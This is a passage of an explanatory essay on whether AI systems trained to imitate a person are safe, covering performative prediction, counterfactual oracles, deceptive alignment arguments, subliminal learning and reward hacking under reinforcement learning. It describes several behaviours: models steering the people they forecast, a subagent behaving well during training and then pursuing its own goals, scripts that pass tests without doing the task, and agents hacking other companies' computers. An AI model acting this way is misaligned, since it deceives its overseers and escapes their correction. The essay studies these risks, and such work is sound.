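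*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave the same twins a harder test. It put the same questions to the twins and the returning participants in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. A model given no information about the individual scored 0.734, and one given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the twins' more than 500 personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

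They also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The average correlation was only 0.20, against 0.08 for the model that knew nothing about anyone. Correlation is the more relevant test for the engineer's owners, because a machine can score well on accuracy by answering as an average engineer would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that models with a low average error often stayed close to what is typical of people in general.

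Newer results look better, but they come from a different kind of test. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a German panel survey that had recorded more than 900 answers from each respondent in 2023 alone. On 183 held-back questions, the best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.59. The model did better with a person's raw answers than with a written summary of them. The test questions came from the same panel as the answers the twins had seen, whereas Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies, so the two correlations don't show how much the twins themselves have improved.

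Surveys are also far easier to imitate than a day of messages. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the engineer's situation by simulating people who were chatting with an AI assistant. One model read a conversation and described the user. A second model played the user from that description and also rated the likeness from 1 to 10. The average rating over 700 conversations was 3.41 at first, and it rose to 6.10 after ten rounds in which models compared the real and simulated conversations and revised the description. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The test favored the simulator because each description came from the same conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce.

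*Who are you?* (2026) examines whether a machine can imitate someone more convincingly than that person's friends can. It would be impressive if the engineer's imitator met this standard, but the standard is still a kind of Turing test and would not address Yudkowsky's undetectable Ys.

These studies are also all too small to reveal rare differences. Kinzinger and Hartmann scored over 2.1 million answers, but these were divided among sixty ways of building a twin, or about 35,000 answers each. Even if one of those ways had matched every answer, they could have been 95 per cent confident only that its error rate was below about one in 12,000.

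## Keeping the imitator from changing what it copies

Suppose the firm trains its machine with the logarithmic score while the engineer is still at work. If she approves a certain bracket 70% of the time, a perfect imitator gives approval a probability of 70% and averages −0.61, the best possible score. But if she started approving that bracket 95% of the time, a machine that predicted this would average −0.20. So once a machine imitates her perfectly, it can raise its score only by making her more predictable.

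It could do this by influencing the engineer herself, perhaps by showing her drafts until she gets into the habit of sending them unchanged. It could also influence the data it will meet later, since dull answers could drive away clients with unusual requests and leave those who are easier to deal with. Or it could influence the scoring, for example by persuading whoever rates the likeness to give generous scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, and notes that such changes can be good. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make its own predictions false.

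### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the machine shows the engineer its forecast before she replies. If she sees a 50 per cent chance that she will approve the drawing, she studies it with an open mind and approves half the time. If she sees 95 per cent, she takes approval for granted, and approves 95 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected log losses (the score with its sign reversed) differ:

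$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5) \approx 0.69, \qquad -(0.95\ln 0.95 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.20.$$

A machine that chooses forecasts by their score will show her 95 per cent. That forecast will pass any check of its accuracy, even though seeing it has made her stop looking properly for cracked welds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that actively shape people's behaviour while no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

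*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points. The log loss (lower is better) is 0.67 at 60 per cent and 0.33 at both 10 and 90, so a machine choosing among these forecasts by score alone would have no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely to the one that makes it likely.

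Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point, so it usually isn't honest. A coin-flip example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) helps show why. In a version about the engineer, with numbers chosen for illustration, she approves a bracket 70 per cent of the time when she sees no forecast, and with probability $0.7 + 0.2(p - 0.5)$ when she sees a forecast $p$.

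| Forecast she sees | How often she approves | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The only honest forecast is 75 per cent, but 83 per cent has the smallest error. Exaggerating makes her more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to honest as anyone likes, though the penalty for a given error then varies enormously between forecasts. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for more than two outcomes, and the engineer has far more than two possible replies.

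Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model with settings $\theta$ as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data $Z$ that people produce once that model is in use, and $\ell$ is the loss. In the table, the 83 per cent forecast minimizes this risk. The 75 per cent forecast is *performatively stable*, which means that no other forecast would do better on the data that it produces itself.

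Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast. If the machine starts by forecasting 70 per cent, she approves 74 per cent of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 74, then to 74.8, and so on towards 75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Without these conditions, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any online learner whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that seek stable points end up at the model with the highest performative risk.

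Retraining of this kind never searches for a forecast that would change the engineer, but she still ends up approving 75 per cent of the brackets instead of 70. The imitator can therefore influence her without having any incentive to do so.

Real people do drift towards forecasts of their choices. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people did the same choice task five times, and after each round they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The predictions were right 50.7 per cent of the time at first and 59.2 per cent by the end. The AI's way of predicting never changed, so the rise came from changes in the participants' choices. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6 per cent throughout.

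### Whether training finds the opportunity

A machine whose goal is to match the engineer would look for chances to make her predictable. It is less clear that a learned imitator would do the same, because ordinary training adjusts it to the data it receives and never calculates how different outputs would have changed that data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. They built small tests to find out which training methods lead the learner to act on it.

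In one test, a learner makes two predictions at each step. The best answer to both is zero, but answering more than 0.5 to the second makes the first easier at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way passed the test. Many failed under population-based training, which runs a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make their later predictions easier scored better, so the method copied them, though nobody had trained any of them to look ahead.

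In another test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. If it defects, it gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step. A learner trained only for immediate points should always defect. But with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each action is worth, the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefit of having cooperated before.

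Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations change what users like and which users stay. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made it change users' interests more. This extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that the problem may get worse as imitators get better.

The firm would be doing something similar if it tried twenty imitators every month and kept the ones with the best scores. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition as one of the selection pressures that could produce this behaviour. The behaviour could also arise if a model searches through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

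To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence went to the next one. The firm could do the same by moving its machines between engineers every day. Rotation nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the small tests, but it didn't work in the simulated news service.

### Breaking the link between influence and score

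**A fixed record.** The firm could train the machine only on replies that the engineer sent before the machine existed. Its outputs can't change those replies, so influencing her can't improve its score during training. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that the record doesn't determine what the machine will do afterwards. Old data contain no cases in which taking account of its own influence would have helped or hurt the machine. One machine might predict her as if she would never see the forecast, and another might look for a forecast that would come true once she saw it. Both could fit the record equally well. A fixed record also rules out learners that keep asking her for help, such as the one Cohen and colleagues designed, because each answer adds to the record.

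**No credit for later effects.** The firm could instead score each output separately, ignoring its later effects. Boring unusual clients until they leave would then not improve the machine's score. But the 95 per cent forecast improves the score for the same reply it predicts, so this remedy leaves that incentive in place. Krueger and colleagues' tests also show that a learner trained on immediate results may still favour actions that improve later ones.

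Ignoring later effects also prevents most AI systems from learning to plan from their results. *MONA* (2025) makes up for this by adding an overseer's judgment of how much each action will help later. A system gains nothing from a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand, although it can still cheat within a single step. An imitator needs this help less because it can copy the engineer's foresight. If the engineer is also the overseer, her approval becomes another thing the machine can influence.

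**Scoring only hidden outputs.** Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions but gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer. For the engineer, a random device might hide the machine's forecast on one request in a hundred. She would reply unaided, and a program would compare her reply with the forecast. On the other ninety-nine requests, she would see the forecast, and the machine would get nothing whatever she did. Its reward is

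$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the output $o$ stays hidden and 0 otherwise, $F$ is what actually happens, and $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. In the example from the table, the machine should now forecast 70 per cent, because that is how often she approves when she sees no forecast. It gains nothing by exaggerating.

The forecast will be wrong whenever the engineer sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on what the oracle announced. A company that would have made 6 without an announcement made 7.8 after the oracle announced 6. With training, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. The error in public forecasts is a defect in an oracle for investors but not in an imitator, which is supposed to do what the engineer would have done without it.

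The design has other limits. The machine learns only from the hidden cases, so the firm needs about 100,000 requests to collect 1,000 scored replies. The scoring has to be automatic and impossible to tamper with, and nobody can look at a hidden output to judge how much it sounds like her. The firm also can't put the same question to a second machine while the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict what the engineer would write after reading the second machine's answer.

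Hiding today's forecast doesn't undo the effect of last year's, either. If seeing hundreds of forecasts has got her used to approving certain brackets, she may keep approving them when the screen is blank. The machine has no incentive to cause this as long as each reward depends on a single answer, but it can happen anyway.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the world model the machine uses for planning. The firm would then never have to withhold a real answer, but it would rely on that model to predict correctly what she does unaided.

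**Two machines in competition.** The firm could have the machine forecast what the engineer would do with and without seeing a draft reply, and then decide whether to show her one. Each forecast already allows for what she sees, so it can't make itself true. The machine could still give a false forecast to influence the firm's decision. Hudson gives an example that fits this case. Suppose she would catch a certain fault 50 per cent of the time without a draft and 25 per cent of the time with one. If the machine forecasts both figures accurately, the firm shows her no draft, and the machine's expected log score is −0.69. If it falsely gives 20 per cent for the case without a draft, the firm shows her one, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

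Hudson's solution is to get predictions from two machines and score each by how much better it does than the other. If the engineer becomes easier to predict, both do better by the same amount, and the gain cancels out. In a toy environment, training on this score could eliminate manipulation that models had already learned. But the main proofs assume that every machine has the true probabilities, which no real imitator of the engineer would have.

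Hubinger and colleagues consider having a model predict a world that its outputs don't influence. They would do this by *conditioning* the model, which means giving it observations and having it predict what would come next. For example, the firm might give the model documents from an engineering office that uses no AI, followed by the client's request.

If the documents describe something improbable, however, the model may infer an improbable cause. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so if they do in the documents, the model might infer that a deceptive AI has taken over, and start predicting that AI's outputs. It might be better to describe people who had promised in advance to ignore the predictor if a certain number came up in a random draw, as with the counterfactual oracle. The model could still infer that somebody had rigged the draw.

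Other predictors are a more serious problem, because even if nobody reads the imitator's output, another AI may predict what that output would have been, and people may read the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore concluded that the imitator probably has to predict a world without powerful AI.

Predicting the past might achieve this, since the model's output can't affect a day that is already over. But the model has evidence that somebody later built it, so it may skew every history it predicts towards ones that lead to that event. The firm would also have a simpler problem, because an engineer from ten years ago knows nothing about this year's steel. Hubinger and colleagues would ideally want a model that never considers the effects of its own predictions, but they don't know how to define all those effects or train such a model.

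Several of these failures require a model that reasons about its own existence and about other AIs. Predicting whether one engineer will approve a bracket barely requires such reasoning, so the firm could probably use the method for routine requests, but the risk grows as the imitation becomes broader.

### When imitations enter the record

After a year, the terminal's log contains replies from the engineer, replies from the machine, and replies that she wrote after reading the machine's. If the firm trains a new imitator on this log, the new imitator learns from all three.

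Training on the machine's own replies would do little harm if it were a perfect imitator, but some kinds of reply could still be lost by chance. Suppose the engineer raises a certain objection in one reply out of a thousand. A log of 1,000 replies from her perfect imitator has a 37 per cent chance of not including it. If the objection is missing, a second machine that learns only from that log, and never sends a kind of reply it hasn't seen, will never raise it. Neither will any later machine trained in the same way on the second one's replies. The firm can prevent this by adding enough of the engineer's own replies each time it trains a new machine.

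Imperfect imitators also introduce errors, and the direction of those errors is hard to predict. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studied language models trained on the output of earlier models. The political lean of the output grew stronger, grew weaker or reversed, depending on the original human text. The properties of text from one part of the internet had little effect on what the models wrote for another part. The firm therefore couldn't rely on general results and would have to test for drift on its own log.

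Labels would let the firm remove the machine's replies, but they wouldn't help with the replies that the engineer wrote under its influence. Those replies may also give the new record thousands of examples of a forecast changing what she did, where the old record had none. A later imitator could learn from them that she usually approves a drawing after seeing a forecast of 95 per cent. If it also had an incentive to make her predictable, it could do so by showing her such forecasts.

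Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, in which a model gets better at predicting people as they are, from steering, in which it changes them. The firm can't tell from a rising score which has happened. It could compare the engineer's recent replies with those she sent before the first machine arrived, but some differences would come from things she would have learned anyway, such as the right load for that bolt.

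## Whether training to imitate produces other aims

Training a machine only to predict the engineer's replies might still give it other aims, because a network that learns to predict someone who plans may come to contain a planner of its own, with a goal that nobody chose. Cohen and Hutter, writing in *AI Magazine*, think this is very unlikely to lead to human extinction.

### The argument that imitation is safe

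Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans with such control would let everyone die. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would differ from people on both counts, so anyone could tell it from a person. Training pushes a learner towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, so an advanced learner should end up far from that outcome. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must show that every step leading to it is plausible.

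The argument covers only the worst outcomes, not ordinary mistakes such as letting a cracked weld through, which people make all the time. It also has to assume that the machine's good behaviour will carry over to situations its training never covered, because the score compares the machine with the engineer only on requests in the record.

A commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected that nobody has ever had the chance to rule the world, so there are no data on what a human would do with that much power. The commenter added that some people would surely use it to subjugate everyone else. Someone replied that subjugation isn't extinction, and that very few people would want a world with nobody left to praise them. The reply also pointed to the number of imitators there would be, none of which would become all-powerful overnight. The commenter agreed that imitation was probably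 safe, but only because it seemed unlikely to give an AI that much power. For one machine at a terminal, this is the stronger argument of the two, because it doesn't depend on how anyone would handle absolute power. It is less reassuring when applied to a thousand copies running at 100 times human speed.

Cohen and Hutter then restate six arguments for the opposite conclusion in their own words and answer them. Not everyone who first made these arguments was confident in them. Christiano thinks his is only possibly correct, and the writer Gwern Branwen considers his scenario just plausible enough to discuss.

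### A planner that directs attention

The attention director argument comes from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. To predict how the engineer will design a pump mounting, a machine has to decide what to think about, such as whether to work out the vibration before the cost. Whatever part of it makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources. The part that directs attention will notice this and try to take control.

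Cohen and Hutter doubt the word "most", because control is mainly useful for long-term goals and a prediction is over quickly. But their main objection is to the last step. To seek control of the world, the attention director has to believe that its choices affect the world, and it could model their effects in two ways. On a narrow model, a choice affects only the current computation, and nothing matters after that ends. On a wide model, a choice changes the state of a computer on Earth, and through it everything else. Both models fit all its experience, because manufacturers take great care to stop a running calculation from leaking out of a computer. The narrow model is simpler, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will adopt it and have no reason to look for leaks.

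Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model adds complexity beyond the knowledge of Earth that the machine already needs to predict the engineer, even though Earth contains the machine. Making a choice means comparing it with alternatives, but a description of Earth contains only the action that the attention director really takes. To consider any other action, the wide model needs an extra rule for inserting that action into the description.

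Cohen and Hutter say that nothing after the prediction matters to the attention director's goal. This seems right for a machine that learns from a fixed record, but not for one whose forecasts the engineer reads. If a forecast of 95 per cent leads her to approve a drawing, the forecast becomes accurate because of its effect on her. A log full of such cases would give the attention director evidence for the wide model and a reason to use it.

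### Beings who broadcast the data

A 2016 essay by Christiano makes a much stranger case, the Cartesian demon argument. It is named after a demon Descartes imagined, who fakes everything a person experiences. A good predictor of a complicated world considers many possible explanations of its data and favours those that fit. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data. They suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating their universe to help explain its own observations, so they send out random sequences, hoping to match those observations. In some version of this explanation, they happen to send exactly the replies in the engineer's log. That version fits the data perfectly, so the beings can then send a well-timed "mistake", such as instructions that lead people to build an AI that serves the beings. A predictor that favours simple explanations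 might give this one significant weight, because "intelligent beings pursue their interests" is a short description.

Cohen and Hutter dispute how seriously to take this possibility. Christiano supposes that the beings choose what to broadcast from among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A predictor could instead model its data as coming directly from a random world of that kind, without the beings. Both explanations must specify which world this is and where the terminal is in it, so Cohen and Hutter think the direct one is much shorter. They add that if the demon were the simplest explanation of such data, we should believe in it ourselves.

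Even a small difference in length would matter. Under the usual formal definition of simplicity, an explanation that takes $K$ bits to describe starts with a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. If the beings add forty bits, their explanation starts with about a trillionth the weight of the direct one. The data can't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same replies until the beings choose to deviate.

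A defender of the argument could reply that including the beings might shorten the description. It is hard to list the chess openings that strong players like, but easy to describe them by giving the rules of chess and saying that the players want to win. Perhaps the shortest description of "important and exploitable worlds" also refers to someone who wants to exploit them. Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligent beings wouldn't necessarily broadcast random sequences. The beings would also have to be willing to put resources into a scheme that is probably futile and whose success they could never verify. Nobody has calculated the length of either description, but the argument is hard to believe because it depends on a long chain of suppositions about what the beings would want.

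### Good behaviour until training ends

Deceptive alignment is the most practical of the six worries. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper on learned optimizers by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, who claimed only that it might happen. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training gives the network a request from the record and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the engineer's actual reply more likely.

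This process might produce a network that only works out how likely she is to do each thing and gives those probabilities, or one containing a subagent, a part with goals and beliefs of its own. Suppose the subagent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its answers during training determine how its parameters change, and that its answers after training will affect the world. It then has a reason to imitate her perfectly during training, which protects its goals from change and earns the same score as the first network would get. After training, it has a reason to pursue those goals.

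One of Cohen and Hutter's two objections is that the task doesn't require the subagent to have those beliefs. The subagent only has to help with one prediction, so it can treat the world as ending when that computation ends. It also doesn't need a concept of itself, since present planning programs work without one.

That argument is convincing for a network trained only on bracket requests. But most firms would start from a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about how developers train and use language models. It would already contain all three beliefs as facts about the world, though a subagent would still have to apply them to itself.

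Their other objection is that the subagent couldn't protect itself. Another part of the network has to work out what the engineer would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve the result, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this, because it can only approve or not, and that choice gives it almost no control over how thousands of parameters change.

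If the subagent and the imitating part share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent's contribution to fade. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in sound recordings. If its trainers stop giving it recordings, it will gradually lose the ability to name the artists as its parameters adapt to the pictures.

They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design. It would be weaker, for instance, if approval worked like a switch held firmly on. Small changes to the parameters behind such a switch wouldn't affect the output or the score, so training would do little to change them.

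### Optimal plans, villains and spare planners

The other three arguments are simpler. David Krueger, who led the work on hidden incentives, suggested in 2019 that "do this in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". An imitator might therefore learn the simpler idea, and the best possible way to do almost anything may begin with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that what a learner infers has to fit all its data at once. It would be odd to conclude that the engineer acts like a human on most requests and like an ideal planner on a few. Nobody, however thorough, has ever behaved as if trying to take over the world to complete an ordinary engineering task.

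In an earlier discussion, Krueger called a similar reply very good but worried that neural networks may learn in jumps, first grasping that people plan and only later that they plan within limits and with bad habits. The network could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make the correction if the better explanation is only a small change away. The owners still wouldn't know how long that would take, so they would be wise not to connect a half-trained imitator to anything.

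Branwen's argument comes from a 2022 short story in which a machine that imitates human text decides it is reading the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by acting it out. Cohen and Hutter think the machine would reach this conclusion only if someone set it up that way, and that even then it would be imitating a human author, who can write that a character conquers the world without knowing how to do it. This answer covers only plans beyond the author's ability. If a client asked the engineer's imitator for a story in which a machine sabotages a crane, the method in the story might well work, because the engineer knows about cranes.

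Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability will operate on its own. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what they do, and returns a plan. A plan to buy computers by sending emails achieves nothing unless something sends the emails. The routine could act directly only if it were run with changes to the computer's own memory as the available actions, which has nothing to do with imitating a person.

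### When an honest model is too complex

Several of these replies assume that the learner prefers simple hypotheses. The answers to the attention director and the Cartesian demon depend on this assumption at every step. Much of the answer to Krueger also depends on it, as does the claim that a deceptive subagent would need unnecessary beliefs. The claim that training would gradually eliminate the subagent doesn't depend on it, and neither do the answers to Branwen and to Yudkowsky's 2023 argument. So if the simplest accurate model of a person turned out to be dangerous, about half of Cohen and Hutter's case would count against them.

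Yudkowsky observed that predicting a human can be harder than being one, which helps explain how that could happen. Suppose the engineer reads a load off an instrument and types it in, which takes no skill. A machine with access only to the terminal has to estimate the load, so it will score better if it knows more than she does about steel, pumps and the effects of cold weather. Such knowledge keeps improving its logarithmic score long after the machine has surpassed her ability. The machine could then do things she can't, even though its replies would still look like hers.

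Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, took this further in the online exchange where Christiano distinguished upstream and downstream optimizers. Kosoy assumed that an imitator learns roughly as the simplicity rule describes. A hypothesis that models the engineer directly would have to describe her brain, which takes an enormous number of bits. But brains aren't random, so someone who understood evolution and everything else that made people what they are could work out many features of her brain instead of listing them. A hypothesis that contains such a reasoner could be far shorter than the direct one, and would then start with far more weight. Kosoy expected the reasoner to be an agent with goals.

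The numbers could be very unfavourable. Suppose, for illustration, that the honest model takes a million more bits than the clever agent but predicts each reply slightly better, by 0.01 nats on average. The number of replies needed before it catches up is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 2}{0.01} \approx 69 \text{ million}.$$

At 100 replies a day and 250 working days a year, this would take nearly 2,800 years. If the agent predicts just as well as the honest model, the honest model never catches up. Cohen and colleagues' online learner has a related weakness, because it has to ask for help more often to keep its guarantee when the true model starts with less weight.

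Other participants asked whether speed would change the result. A reasoner that works everything out from evolution might be short to describe but very slow to run, and a neural network's size limits what it can contain. Kosoy replied that the agent would need little computation beyond what simulating a brain already takes, so only an extreme penalty on slowness would exclude it, and that such a penalty might also stop the imitator from learning well. Another participant thought that ordinary training methods penalize complexity more than slowness.

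Cohen and Hutter's answer to the Cartesian demon also suggests a reply to Kosoy. A reasoner with no goals could presumably infer whatever the agent can about the engineer, and it would be simpler because its description wouldn't have to include goals. Kosoy anticipated this reply, and argued from a new theory of rational agents that reasoning at that level can't be fully separated from pursuing goals. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a good enough reasoner can exist without goals, which nobody has settled. Kosoy found it very plausible that the language models of the time weren't yet capable enough for the argument to apply, but couldn't name a test that would show when they were.

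A later critic raised a different problem with relying on pure imitation. Adults keep learning while they work on a project for months, and an AI doing the same work would need some way to update its parameters as it ran. The critic expected the updates to come from a method other than imitation. The problem hardly affects a machine that answers brackets for eight hours and starts afresh the next morning. But if the firm wanted the machine to gain ten years of experience, the guarantee from imitation might cover only the first day.

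### Traits hidden in numbers

Researchers can't yet test most of these claims, but they have found that imitation can pass on more than anyone intended. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up another's traits from data seemingly unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love owls and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, to produce the same continuations, and then ask it for its favourite animal. Hughes (2026), in the news report *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, writes that students chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the control models. Students can also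 pick up harmful traits. The report's title quotes one student's answer, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two further studies in which misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Let $\Delta$ be the small change to the parameters that made the teacher love owls, and let the matrix $J$ record how the model's answers to the number prompts respond to each parameter. When the student takes a small step towards the teacher's answers, its parameters move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

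$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore usually moves towards the teacher's change, and never away from it, whatever the prompts are about. In a model that started from different parameters, the same change might have nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started separately.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a model to love an animal works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. Reversing the change along that vector removed more than half of the student's new preference. The vector also helped to predict which traits would transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector directly did not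 change the model's stated favourite, and no student acquired those preferences.

Later experiments have given conflicting evidence about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained their students with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original network unchanged. The result depended heavily on the add-on's size. One model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After learning from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 1 per cent with a very small add-on, 50.4 per cent with a medium one and about 10 per cent with a very large one. Removing the standard opening instruction, which the student had seen throughout training, cut the 50.4 per cent to 12.9. The effect vanished when they trained the whole network, and they concluded that it was fragile.

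Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning when they trained a whole network, though a small one. They also found it between models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or design, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference. Among the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting parameters and the order of their training data both differed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of continuing lists of numbers.

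Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. In one family of models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In another, they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers, or how they relate to the prompt, must matter there too.

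The teachers already had the traits that the students picked up, so none of this shows that imitation creates aims from nothing. The engineer doesn't share starting parameters with any network, so the theory doesn't apply to a machine that learns from her own replies. It applies much better to a machine that learns from its predecessor's replies, especially if the firm builds both from the same base model. If the first machine had acquired a bad aim, its replies about brackets could pass that aim on to the second, and the firm could read every reply and find nothing wrong. This is a case of the X-and-only-X problem that doesn't require anyone to intend the extra effect.

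Tang and colleagues also tested a newer method, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies the probability of every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use such methods to finish training their models, so a hidden trait could spread more widely than the experiments with numbers suggest.

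### What reinforcement learning adds

Today's chatbots and agents offer limited evidence about advanced imitators, because they weren't trained only to imitate. They all began by learning to predict human text, but their developers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, whether or not a person would have done it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, described all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model.

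If the predictive model gives an output $x$ the probability $P_0(x)$, the trained model $P$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[R(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each original probability by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ and then rescales them all so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an accurate imitator of the engineer rewrites control scripts honestly, but has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a script that passes the test without doing the task. On a hard task, the honest attempts fail and get a reward of 0, while the trick gets 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chance of the trick rises to about 2 per cent. With $\beta = 0.05$, the trick becomes 485 times as likely as all the honest attempts together, because the penalty for departing from the imitator is only about 0.69, less than the reward of 1.

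This problem is worse with a real predictor, which has to learn the trusted person's behaviour from limited data. Cohen, Hutter and their co-authors argue that the penalty then becomes unreliable. In an unfamiliar situation, the data don't determine what the engineer would do, so the predictor has to assign some probability to actions she would never take. The reward can then push the trained model towards those actions, with only a small penalty for taking them.

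For this reason, the behaviour of deployed models, good or bad, is weak evidence about pure imitation. If AI agents broke into another company's computers during a security test, they might have done so because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for high scores, however they got them. An accurate imitator of an ordinary engineer would not have done this. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime may do so because its developers rewarded refusals. Cohen and Hutter defend imitation, but not reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious threat to human survival.

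A model that has only learned to predict text is a better test, and the models in Tang and colleagues' experiments were of that kind before the researchers made them favor particular animals. But most of those models were tiny and far too weak to support a hidden planner of the sort Kosoy or Hubinger had in mind. Much of what people now post online comes from chatbots, so a larger model trained on the recent internet would be imitating reinforcement learners as well as humans, and it would be hard to tell which of them a bad habit came from.

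## Building an AI that only imitates

Suppose the firm still wants a machine that imitates the engineer, and plans to train it by prediction alone. Its owners have to write down what counts as imitating her. A cautious specification might look like this:

1. The machine copies the engineer as she was on 1 March, working without help from any AI. It copies the replies she typed, before the logging software cut any of them short.

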